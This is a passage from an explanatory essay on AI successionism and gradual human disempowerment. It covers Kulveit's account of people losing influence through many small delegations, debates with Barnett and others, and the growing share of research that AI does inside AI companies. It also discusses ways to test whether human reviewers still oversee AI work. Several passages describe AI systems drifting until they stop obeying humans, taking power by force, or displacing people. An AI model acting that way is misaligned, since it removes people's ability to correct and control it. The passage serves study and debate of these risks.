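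If he is right, we can learn little about whether the view is true from its popularity among AI developers. Suppose someone gives it a 20 percent chance of being true. If it would have spread equally well whether true or false, they should still give it 20 percent after learning that half the industry believes it.

The first commenter on Kulveit's essay thought it bad form to explain opponents psychologically before answering their arguments, and said that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom, and that explaining how any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. So readers who find successionism less attractive after reading the essay have learned nothing about whether it is mistaken. The same reasoning applies to people's horror of being replaced, since evolution would have produced that horror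 whether or not replacement was bad.

Kulveit does answer the arguments briefly in an appendix. His best point is that successionists defend the claim that *some* succession might one day be good, then rely on the bolder claim that the succession now likely to happen would be good. He would accept that a wiser humanity might choose to hand over power after long reflection. He also thinks people confuse being persuaded with making moral progress. For example, some users of GPT-4o, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2024, formed emotional attachments to it and campaigned for its rights, though few people would want it to run the world. Faggella does distinguish good successions from bad ones, and he could reply that this is why he wants criteria. But he does not yet offer a way to test whether a particular system meets them.

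### Whether becoming posthuman is also replacement

In 2026 the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström wrote about people who welcome the end of humanity, and Samuel's article brought the subject to a much larger audience. Torres complains that such accounts overlook people who hope for a posthuman future of their own, such as Altman and Amodei. Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that offered to preserve his brain for uploading, and Amodei writes that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. In Torres's view, the two camps disagree about who should replace humanity.

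Torres is right that both plans could end with no biological humans. But Amodei also warns of the risks of uploading, and neither man has called for ordinary people to die out, though a plan can be dangerous even if no one intends harm. Torres infers extinction from what posthumans would probably do with people they had no use for, so the charge depends on that prediction.

The two plans differ most for a person who expects to survive uploading. Torres's comparison is most convincing for people who would refuse to upload, since they could end up equally powerless under posthumans or native AI minds and might not care which.

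Torres groups the posthuman plans under the label *TESCREAL*, an acronym coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru for a set of beliefs that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. It is broad enough to cover both Yudkowsky, who has campaigned for years to stop AI from replacing humanity, and people trying to build superintelligence as quickly as they can.

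Samuel thinks critics also need a positive vision, and that defending humans as they are will not supply one. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo calls on people to remain profoundly human. Samuel takes this kind of response to mean using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She answers that there has never been a fixed human condition to protect, since farming changed the shape of human jaws and algorithms are now changing people's attention. She wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to embrace and which to refuse. Successionists could accept most of that, but they would disagree with her about who gets to decide, because she leaves that decision to humans.

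### Musk and the bootloader

In August 2014 Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, after which it is no longer needed. In April 2025 Musk repeated the idea, but no longer expressed hope that it was wrong or called it unfortunate. Ginevra Davis, who quotes both posts in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, saw a mix of resignation and awe in the second.

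On 5 October 2026 Musk went further, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" in a post reproduced in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, read it as a claim that humanity had been preparing the way for a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had recast an old warning as a possible success while still warning about the dangers of AI.

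Marcus reads more into the remark than Musk said. Musk did not say that humans should die out, and a computer does not delete its bootloader. Six months earlier he had sworn that he thought Page insane for being content with extinction. He may see no contradiction if he was objecting to the death of humanity and now accepts its loss of importance. But a bootloader does not control what the computer does next, so the metaphor, taken literally, describes displacement. Musk had gone from hoping to avoid displacement to calling it a success.

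### How many people hold the view

Nobody knows how common successionism is in the AI industry. Samuel writes that it is "not a fringe view", based mainly on who attended the symposium. But the guests had accepted an invitation to an event about replacing humanity, so they were hardly typical of their colleagues. Some preferred to merge with machines. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

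Press accounts can make the view sound more extreme than the evidence behind them. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price about people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". According to the headline, they hope for extinction, but in the article Landymore writes only that some are fairly comfortable with the possibility.

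In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it unavoidable and better than everybody dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had already found many people who counted rule by a benevolent AI among the better outcomes. These people accept a displacement that leaves humans alive, and many would presumably be appalled by Shiller's plan for extinction. Outside the industry, Americans did not regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable, according to a poll described in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026).

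A small survey could provide better evidence. If about 5 percent of AI researchers were successionists, a random sample of roughly 460 would measure the share to within two percentage points, provided they answered honestly. The survey would have to ask separately whether respondents expect displacement, whether they could tolerate it and whether they want it, and then whether any humans should be left. It could also test Kulveit's theory, which implies that people who work closest to the most advanced systems should be more sympathetic to successionism.

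## How humans could lose decisions without a takeover, 2025–2026

Humans could lose control of the future even if nobody in the AI industry wanted that and no AI system ever tried to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen through many ordinary decisions to let AI do a job because it does the job better or more cheaply. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot work without people. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also influence them by being needed as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI removes that need, votes and strikes will have less force.

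### What people gain from being needed

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Most people get their money from work, and companies make what people want because people can pay for it. If AI does the work, most of the income will go to whoever owns the AI, and companies will have less reason to make things for everyone else.

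A hypothetical supermarket chain has 400 buyers, who decide what food to order and from whom. At first, an AI system forecasts demand and the buyers approve every order. Less food goes to waste, so the company lets the system place small orders by itself. Suppliers adopt AI agents too, and negotiations that used to take a week finish in seconds. A rival that keeps its human buyers has to charge more and loses customers. Ten years later, the system places ten million small orders a week, adjusting them as prices and the weather change. The 100 remaining buyers review only the orders it marks as unusual.

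Wages might give little warning of such a change. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. People who owned shares or received state payments might still be well off. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, because people get richer but decide less. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

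Governments also depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed them for taxes and soldiers. Governments funded mainly by oil need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and AI profits might have the same effect. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated security force might never refuse. In the supermarket example, the government once collected income tax from thousands of buyers, drivers and farm workers, and now collects most of its revenue from a few automated companies. Its food agency has dismissed most of its inspectors and relies on the companies' data.

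This account of history is disputed. In an online discussion that Kulveit started, one commenter said that the powerful had always needed the labour of the masses and had usually treated them badly anyway. The commenter argued that ordinary people gained power when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, and will lose it when AI weapons make such armies useless. Kulveit replied that one form of power can often be converted into another, as when a government uses oil money to hire mercenaries. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay on technology and power, calls the firearms theory credible but the effect of guns overstated, since the crossbow was comparable to the early musket.

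The commenter is right that being needed is not enough to protect people. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people and treated them brutally. Being needed helps people who can withhold what others need, for example by striking, resigning or refusing to enlist. People in free societies would therefore lose the most to AI, because they have been able to use this bargaining power.

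Culture has always depended on people to carry its ideas and customs, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now write stories, pass on ideas and respond to what other systems write, so an idea could spread because they process it easily, even if it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early, mostly harmless example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

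The supermarket's customers might ask an AI assistant what to cook and let it do the shopping. The assistant and the chain's ordering system would then largely decide what a family eats. The family might enjoy their dinners more than before but would know little about food prices or farming beyond what the assistant told them.

Human culture could thrive in this situation and still have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but who are marginal in the states that govern them.

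### How one loss leads to another

People normally use one of these systems to correct another. If a market fails, voters can demand regulation. Suppose journalists discover that the chain and its rivals have almost stopped buying from small farms, though no manager decided this. Parliament then passes a law requiring a human buyer to approve every order.

At one minute per order, ten million orders a week take about 167,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 4,200 people. The chain has 100 buyers. It warns ministers that shelves will be empty within days, and the ministers ask their officials for an independent estimate. The officials use AI and the companies' own data to produce one, and it matches the warning. Voters ask their assistants about the law and learn, correctly, that it would raise prices. Parliament postpones the law and later drops it.

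Nobody in this story broke a law, and every AI system did what its user asked. People still own the supermarkets and sit in parliament, but they can no longer change how the country gets its food.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then rely on the government for income while it no longer depended on them. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. If it gives voters more direct control, its decisions become more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

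The remedies have these drawbacks, but a well-governed country might be able to cope with them. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a strong democracy, probably because it had sound institutions before it found oil. Its example suggests that countries should strengthen their courts, elections and tax systems before AI provides most of their revenue.

Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that several gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while humans lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt AI progress by leading to strikes, bank failures or the election of a government that closes data centres. People would have the best chance of stopping the process if it hurt many of them early, while they were still needed. In the supermarket example, however, the harm becomes visible only after most of the buyers have gone.

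### Faithful delegates and formal powers

AI might also help people defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent a person faithfully and keep up with faster competitors. Many people are poorly represented now, such as a tenant who can't afford a lawyer or someone with two jobs who has no time to read a long planning proposal. A loyal and competent delegate could give both more influence than they have ever had.

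But people with loyal delegates still compete with each other. Every system in the supermarket example is loyal to somebody, yet together they can produce an outcome that all their users dislike, just as the fish farmers in Alexander's essay ruin a lake they all need. Delegates might be better than people at negotiating a binding agreement to prevent this, which is the best reason to build them. They would do least for people with nothing to bargain with, because even an excellent negotiator can win little for someone whom nobody needs and whose rights no court will enforce.

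A second objection is that shareholders could still legally dismiss a board and voters could still remove a government. Kulveit and colleagues expect such powers to survive but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing law. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is less alarming than it sounds, since the aristocrats declined over generations and many stayed rich.

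Like a parliament that has to keep up with much faster minds, the ministers in the supermarket example had legal power but could not use it well. They had no estimate independent of the companies' data and no way to feed the country if the warning was true.

### Taking a decision back

Each delegation looks reversible at the time. In its first year, the supermarket chain could have switched off the system and returned to its old methods over a weekend. This becomes harder later, partly because of what Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. Once companies and workers expect machines to take over a skill, they stop paying for training in it, and the shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary.

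A profession can shrink quickly even if employers dismiss no one. If careers last forty years and workers are spread evenly by age, a profession that stops recruiting loses a quarter of its members in ten years and half in twenty. The most experienced leave first. Those who remain may be out of practice after years of watching a screen instead of negotiating.

Rebuilding takes time because experienced people have to teach the new ones. Suppose each buyer can train two newcomers at once and the training takes three years. The chain's 100 buyers would become 300 after three years, 900 after six, 2,700 after nine and 8,100 after twelve. The chain would therefore need between nine and twelve years to train enough buyers to reach the 4,200 needed to approve every order.

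The chain could, however, return to fewer and larger orders, which 400 buyers once managed, instead of copying everything the machine does. It would then have enough trained people in less than six years. Customers would have to accept more waste, higher prices and less choice. Suppliers would also have to change, because by then they may have closed their sales offices and built warehouses for hourly deliveries. If only one chain went back, it would lose customers to the others, as the rival with human buyers did at the start.

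Handing a decision back to people therefore requires more than a legal right to switch off a machine. Some people must still know how to do the work, or be able to learn it before the disruption becomes unbearable. They need records they can understand and partners who will deal with them at human speed. Competitors must return to human decision-making at the same time, or somebody must compensate those who do so first. People also need enough political power to insist on these conditions despite opposition from companies that would lose money.

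A society can preserve the conditions for reversing its reliance on AI if it is willing to pay for them. Airlines train pilots to fly by hand although autopilots do most of the flying. A regulator could similarly require every supermarket chain to run one region without AI for a week each year, which would keep some buyers in practice and show whether the country could still feed itself without AI. No company would want to bear the cost alone, but a rule that applied to all would put none at a disadvantage. The argument from lost skills is therefore strongest where nobody has planned for reversal.

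### Whether technology has already decided

Some people think such rules can only delay the outcome. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In their 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, they argue for *technological determinism*, the view that physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order. On this view, competition will lead to full automation even if developers try to build tools that assist workers rather than AI agents that replace whole jobs. They add that automation will probably bring far more benefit than harm, so people should hasten it.

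The essay's evidence is a series of failed attempts to hold technology back. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism from spreading. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Countries stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. The essay gives little weight to the absence of human cloning as a counterexample, because cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

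Commenters in the discussion on Kulveit's page offered counterexamples. The number of nuclear weapons has fallen since its Cold War peak, and no country has used one in war since 1945. China kept silk production from spreading west for centuries, apparently by threatening to execute anyone who revealed the secret, and the Byzantine Empire then guarded it for several centuries more. Both monopolies ended, and software is easier to copy than silkworms are to smuggle. But even a one-generation delay could matter greatly if people used it to learn how to control AI or to protect their institutions. One commenter noted that a car can stop because the driver brakes or because it hits a wall, and that the difference matters to the passengers.

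The essay's examples are also mostly about whether a technology spreads, so they are weaker evidence about how much authority people give it. Two countries with the same technology can make different decisions about it. France and Germany both mastered nuclear power, but France gets most of its electricity from it, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Germany's choice had economic costs, and a country that restricted AI might face much larger ones.

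Kulveit's main reply is that determinism ignores the possibility of better coordination. Humanity is not good at coordinating now, but it could improve and then choose which technologies to develop. He describes a race between two groups. One is building tools for coordination and AI that strengthens human influence, and the other is trying to make human labour worthless. He suspects that those who have staked their careers and fortunes on the second goal will work hard not to see that there is a choice. Drago's *Technocalvinism* likewise argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

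A critic in the same discussion thought Kulveit was relying on a change that might take 100 to 500 years, when the problem it was meant to solve would arrive in 10 to 50. This is a serious difficulty for any plan that depends on a much wiser civilisation, but it matters less for modest steps that existing governments could require now, such as keeping human inspectors or rehearsing without AI.

*Water Above the Ocean* accepts a form of determinism but treats it as a reason for alarm rather than optimism. It argues that if governments will inevitably stop depending on citizens for valuable labour, citizens' welfare will depend on either the kindness of rulers or the power of people who do no economically valuable work, and it considers both unreliable.

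Barnett's views have changed, though he says they have changed less than his critics think. In a 2023 comment that Kulveit quotes, Barnett forecast that humans would retire, keep "nominal titles of power" and give AI systems the real power. The systems' values would then drift until the systems stopped obeying humans. He wrote that this would be very bad, and suggested that people might prevent it by asking AI systems, which in this scenario are not deceiving anyone, to predict the danger and advise on how to avoid it. Kulveit thought Barnett had forgotten this argument against inevitability when he wrote the later essay.

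Barnett answered that he should have distinguished two kinds of disempowerment. He considers it wrong for AI systems to take power by force. But if humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes, he thinks the result will probably be good or at least neutral. He expects AI to produce medical advances that save billions of lives, and so much wealth that people can easily live on dividends, welfare, family support, charity or jobs where customers prefer a human. When a commenter asked about AI systems legally buying up farmland until people starved, he agreed that this would be terrible but thought that much wealth would make it very unlikely.

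Another commenter replied that a society should not make more than 90 percent of its people dependent on welfare or charity to survive, because they would have lost the bargaining power that makes others provide for them. Barnett's answer about abundance shows that supporting everyone would be cheap, but not that whoever controlled the wealth would keep paying.

Barnett's distinction also depends on what counts as willing. The supermarket's managers chose every delegation freely, but the buyers did not choose to lose their jobs, and no voter chose a food supply that parliament could not change. A series of voluntary steps can lead to a result that nobody would have accepted at the start, as with the woman who approves 300 small changes to her own mind. A public decision to transfer authority would have a better claim to be voluntary, because people could debate and refuse it.

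### How much AI companies already delegate

The companies that build AI are among its heaviest users, so they offer an early view of how people delegate work to it. According to Winsome Marketing's account of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In April, Claude also completed an open-ended AI safety research project, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without human instructions at each step.

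Eight times as much code may produce less than eight times as much progress. In a discussion of METR researcher Thomas Kwa's note on Anthropic's figures, one reader gave a simple example. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each unit of progress needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could only double the time spent on other work, so useful code could at most double. An eightfold increase therefore implies that AI was also speeding up the other work or that much of the extra code added little. For instance, AI may write longer programs for the same job, and engineers may ask for small tools that nobody would have bothered to make before.

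A later figure comes closer to measuring responsibility. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic as saying that Claude led 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a project usually means choosing methods and deciding what to try next, but it need not include deciding whether the project goes ahead, how much computing power it gets or whether the company releases the result.

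A company could also count how many of its code changes involve a person. AI could write 80 percent of the company's code while people still had a part in 90 percent of the changes, because a person can work on a change without writing most of its code. Their part could range from designing the change to correcting one line, and both would count equally.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined AI's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed,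 and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much Anthropic would slow down if its researchers took the work back from AI. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would progress at 1.2 without it, a fall of 40 percent. With the same 80 percent share, the fall would be about 7 percent at the low end of METR's range and 52 percent at the high end. A company that gave up half its speed while its rivals kept theirs would soon be behind, so each has a strong reason not to go first. The calculation assumes that the researchers could still work as well without AI as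 they used to, which will become less likely the longer they go without practice.

Delegation may go much further soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of the year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Todd extrapolates from less than a year of rapid growth, so he could easily be wrong, especially if the remaining research is the hardest to delegate.

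Humans still visibly make some of the decisions at these companies. Anthropic's managers decided to let METR in and what it could publish. They also set the thresholds that warn when AI research is speeding up too much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. People can respond to such a warning by slowing down, but it is hard to predict from the share of code AI writes or the rate of progress whether they would do so if it meant falling behind.

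Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that Hobbhahn heads, uses the term *AI Handoff* for the process in which humans give AI systems significant decision-making power. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that Apollo would spend much of the rest of the year on automated AI research, with particular emphasis on handoff. The update also warned that companies increasingly use their own models internally, which raises separate questions of law and risk management. Outsiders have few ways to observe this use, so they could easily miss a handoff that happened one project at a time.

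Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI systems' authority by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money the systems spend without supervision. An AI company could also test its reviewers, because a 99 percent approval rate for changes proposed by AI may mean that the changes are excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading them. To find out, the company could secretly insert 100 faulty changes. The reviewers would be exercising real control if they caught 90 of them, but if they caught only five, the AI would in effect be making the decisions.

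## Ways to stay human beside faster minds, 2013–2026

People who turn down an implant or refuse to upload could face a problem similar to that of a supermarket chain that goes back to human buyers, which loses customers unless its rivals do the same. They would still have to live among people who had accepted, and among AI minds that were fast from the start. Engineers and philosophers have suggested several ways such people could live well or keep some say. The Amish, who have declined much of modern technology for over a century, offer some evidence about how refusal works in practice.

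### Joining with machines

In his blog post *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman suggested that people should merge with the faster minds. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the same planet will come into conflict. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" because humans and machines would then form one team whose members cared about each other. Otherwise, humans might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a phrase Musk had already used, and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

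Altman thought the merger could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist. These are odd examples for someone recommending a merger, because in each the machine gains influence over the person. Connecting a brain closely to a computer does not determine which of them will make the decisions.

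In May 2026 he described OpenAI's aim differently, writing that it wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and not entities to replace them (The Nation, 2026). A person can stop using a tool, but that might be impossible after a merger.

According to ForkLog, Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, also wants people to join with machines, so that humans do not end up as pets. He would begin with brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the time it takes a person and a computer to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually uploading. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly doubts that humans can keep their grasp on the world without an accelerated "fusion of man and machine".

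Existing implants are far from this. Neuralink's new trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The company's first participant with the disease, Bradford Smith, can type using only brain signals, according to Silverman.

Even a much better connection would leave the brain as slow as before. Suppose a person connected to a machine does a job in which the machine's share takes 50 minutes and the brain's takes 10. The machine then becomes ten times faster, and later ten times faster again.

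| Machine's share | Brain's share | Total | Part of the time due to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 67% |
| 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 95% |

If a machine could do the brain's share of the work almost instantly, a rival without a brain would finish the last job in 30 seconds, 21 times as fast as a person joined to a machine. That person would be under pressure to let the machine do more of the thinking, until their brain had little left to do. This happened in chess, where a strong player working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for some years after computers overtook the best players, but the programs are now so good that the human adds little. Merging might therefore keep people competitive for a while, and a brain could stay useful for longer in work where customers or the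 law require human judgement.

Altman's hope for a single team has another weakness, which the forum essay *3. Uploading* explains. Having human desires does not make someone care about other people's, which is why we have locks and police. If one upload raised its IQ to 1,000 and another with Stalin's morals reached 10,000, the first would be at the second's mercy. The essay predicts that an unregulated race for self-improvement would end badly for most uploads as well as for biological humans. People with implants would face the same danger if some could buy much better ones than others.

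### A reserve for unmodified humans

People who did not want to join the race might live apart from it, in the reserve that *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes. Even in the most demanding case for the successors, where machines surround the Sun with collectors to capture all its light, they would have to leave only a small gap for the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of light with area πR², where R is its radius, out of a sphere with area 4πd², where d is its distance from the Sun:

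share = πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Some accelerationists conclude that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because they would have so much else. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth $170 billion, is $77.18, and that Arnault would have to want to send you that money, not just be able to afford it.

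Humans might be able to pay for their sunlight by trading with AIs. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in 6 hours and fifteen buns in 4, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia must work 26 hours without trade and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

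The example assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, so a purely selfish Freedonia would take Sylvania's land if doing so saved two. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many owners that work was no longer worth the cost of the hay. Humans could likewise have something to sell and still earn less than the sunlight they use would be worth to someone else.

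Yudkowsky limits his conclusion to superintelligences that do not care about people, and a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a discussion of the same piece, singled out that condition. The condition matters a great deal because very little concern would be enough. A superintelligence would leave the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth if it valued life here at a billionth of what it could do with all the Sun's light. But if developers could give it that much concern, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth.

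If there were several superintelligences, all of them would have to respect the reserve. Yudkowsky expects at least one to want everything, because a company whose AI settled in the woods with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. Somebody would have to enforce the boundary, perhaps a singleton of the kind Bostrom proposed. If humans still made the decisions, they could protect the reserve themselves. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* thought that under even a vaguely democratic system, most people would want to live on Earth in their physical bodies and nobody would dismantle the Sun.

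Successors who did care about humans might also have reasons to interfere. A participant in the discussion of *Sanctuary for Humans* observed that if everyone controls their own share of the universe, one person in a thousand can do something nearly everyone else finds abhorrent, such as torturing copies of a politician they hate. Kind successors would want to inspect the reserve for such abuses, much as governments inspect homes where they suspect child abuse. The inspectors would decide what was acceptable, and the inhabitants could not vote them out.

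### Living on capital

Humans might keep more influence if they owned a large part of the economy. Suppose they start with half of all wealth, but their wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's. Under the growth formula that applied to people with modified minds, the others would own nine times as much after ln(9) / 0.02 ≈ 110 years, leaving humans with 10 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the gap in growth rates.

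| Gap in growth rates | Human share falls to 10% after | Human share falls to 1% after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 44 years | 92 years |
| 2 points | 110 years | 230 years |
| 0.5 points | 440 years | 920 years |
| 0.1 points | 2,200 years | 4,600 years |

A wealth gap could open even if humans invested as well as anyone. Suppose everybody earns 10 percent a year, but humans spend 2 percent of their wealth each year on living while AI-run companies reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows at 8 percent. After 110 years it is more than 6,000 times its starting size but only a tenth of total wealth.

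People that rich could easily slow the decline. Spending $20,000 a year uses 2 percent of a $1 million fortune but only 0.02 percent of a $100 million one. If humans kept their spending modest as their wealth grew, they could hold a large share for thousands of years, though few families have shown that restraint over several generations.

Ownership protects people's comfort better than it protects their control. In most companies, shareholders with more than half of the votes can choose the board, so humans who started with exactly half would be in the minority within the first year, long before they noticed any loss of income. The averages also hide how unequal wealth is now. The poorer half of the world's population holds only about 2 percent of its wealth, so a plan that relies on dividends would do little for them unless governments gave them shares first. Those shares would be worth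 something only as long as courts enforced shareholders' rights, and successors with enough political power could change that.

### Changing slowly, and counting copies once

A person might accept some changes slowly, leaving time to reverse any that went wrong. This would help them stay the person they were, but not keep up with people who changed faster. If a woman let her abilities grow by 5 percent a year while her colleagues doubled theirs every year, after ten years she would be 1.6 times as capable as at the start and they would be about 1,000 times as capable. She could live happily at her own pace if her income and legal rights did not depend on matching them. Otherwise, she would be safe going slowly only if some rule also limited her colleagues' pace.

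One such rule concerns voting. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that duplicates of a person might share a single vote, and *3. Uploading* develops the idea by allotting one vote to each original biological individual. If uploading destroys the person's brain, the upload inherits the vote. If the original survives, or the upload copies itself, they must all divide that one vote.

The rule for counting copies' votes makes a large difference. Suppose 100 million people upload and each upload becomes 1,000 copies, while 10 billion people stay biological. If every mind had a vote, the 100 billion copies would outvote the biological humans ten to one. If all the copies of one person shared a single vote, the biological humans would have 99 percent of the votes.

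The essay would divide human rights and moral worth among copies as it divides votes, but a thousandth of a right not to be tortured protects nobody, so each copy would need the whole right. After thirty years, two copies might also have different spouses, jobs and politics, and would have good reason to object to being counted as half a citizen each because of a decision their original made. The rule does not cover native AI minds, because they have no biological original to count.

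A commenter doubted that fairness requires giving uploads a vote, since no society has let every human vote, and suggested that troublesome uploads could be switched off. The reply was that advanced societies have become more equal partly because sabotage has become easier, and that they cannot safely leave even a few skilled people with a serious grievance. This is a practical reason to include uploads, and it would no longer hold if AI systems became good enough at preventing sabotage.

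Voting rules alone would not stop uploads from outcompeting everyone else at work. The essay suggests banning some of their advantages, or allowing them only under conditions such as less mental privacy and close supervision. It also proposes a legal system to enforce these rules, run by a well-aligned superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. Biological humans would keep their majority, but they would depend on police and judges whose reasoning they could not check.

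### What people would do

Even if one of these arrangements worked, people might have little left to do. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri expects people who lose their work to AI to lose whatever meaning, mastery, belonging and status the work gave them, as well as their main source of income, and a state payment can replace only the income.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would remain if everything went well and we reached a "solved world", in which technology is fully mature, everyone has plenty and machines can do any task better than people. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the difficulty, because many of the things people usually say they would fill their time with also have a practical purpose that technology could take over. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead. Shopping would be pointless if a machine already knew what you would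 like best, and a robot might be better than a parent at settling the baby.

He finds quite a lot left. Pleasure does not need a purpose, and a mind could enjoy beauty or understanding without being useful to anyone. People can also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to use a club instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Some tasks also require a particular person. If your friend wants you to write her a song yourself, a machine cannot do it for you, even if its song would be better. Rituals, promises and the memory of the dead can give people purposes of this kind.

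This makes it plausible that unaltered people could live well beside much more capable minds, and it fits Agar's view that some goods exist only inside a human practice. But Bostrom assumes that the machines are friendly and everyone has enough, which are the conditions a reserve or a share portfolio is supposed to secure. Most of the remaining purposes are also private or social. People who cared about discovering cures or governing their country would have to do it as a kind of game, knowing that a machine could do it properly.

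### How the Amish decline technology

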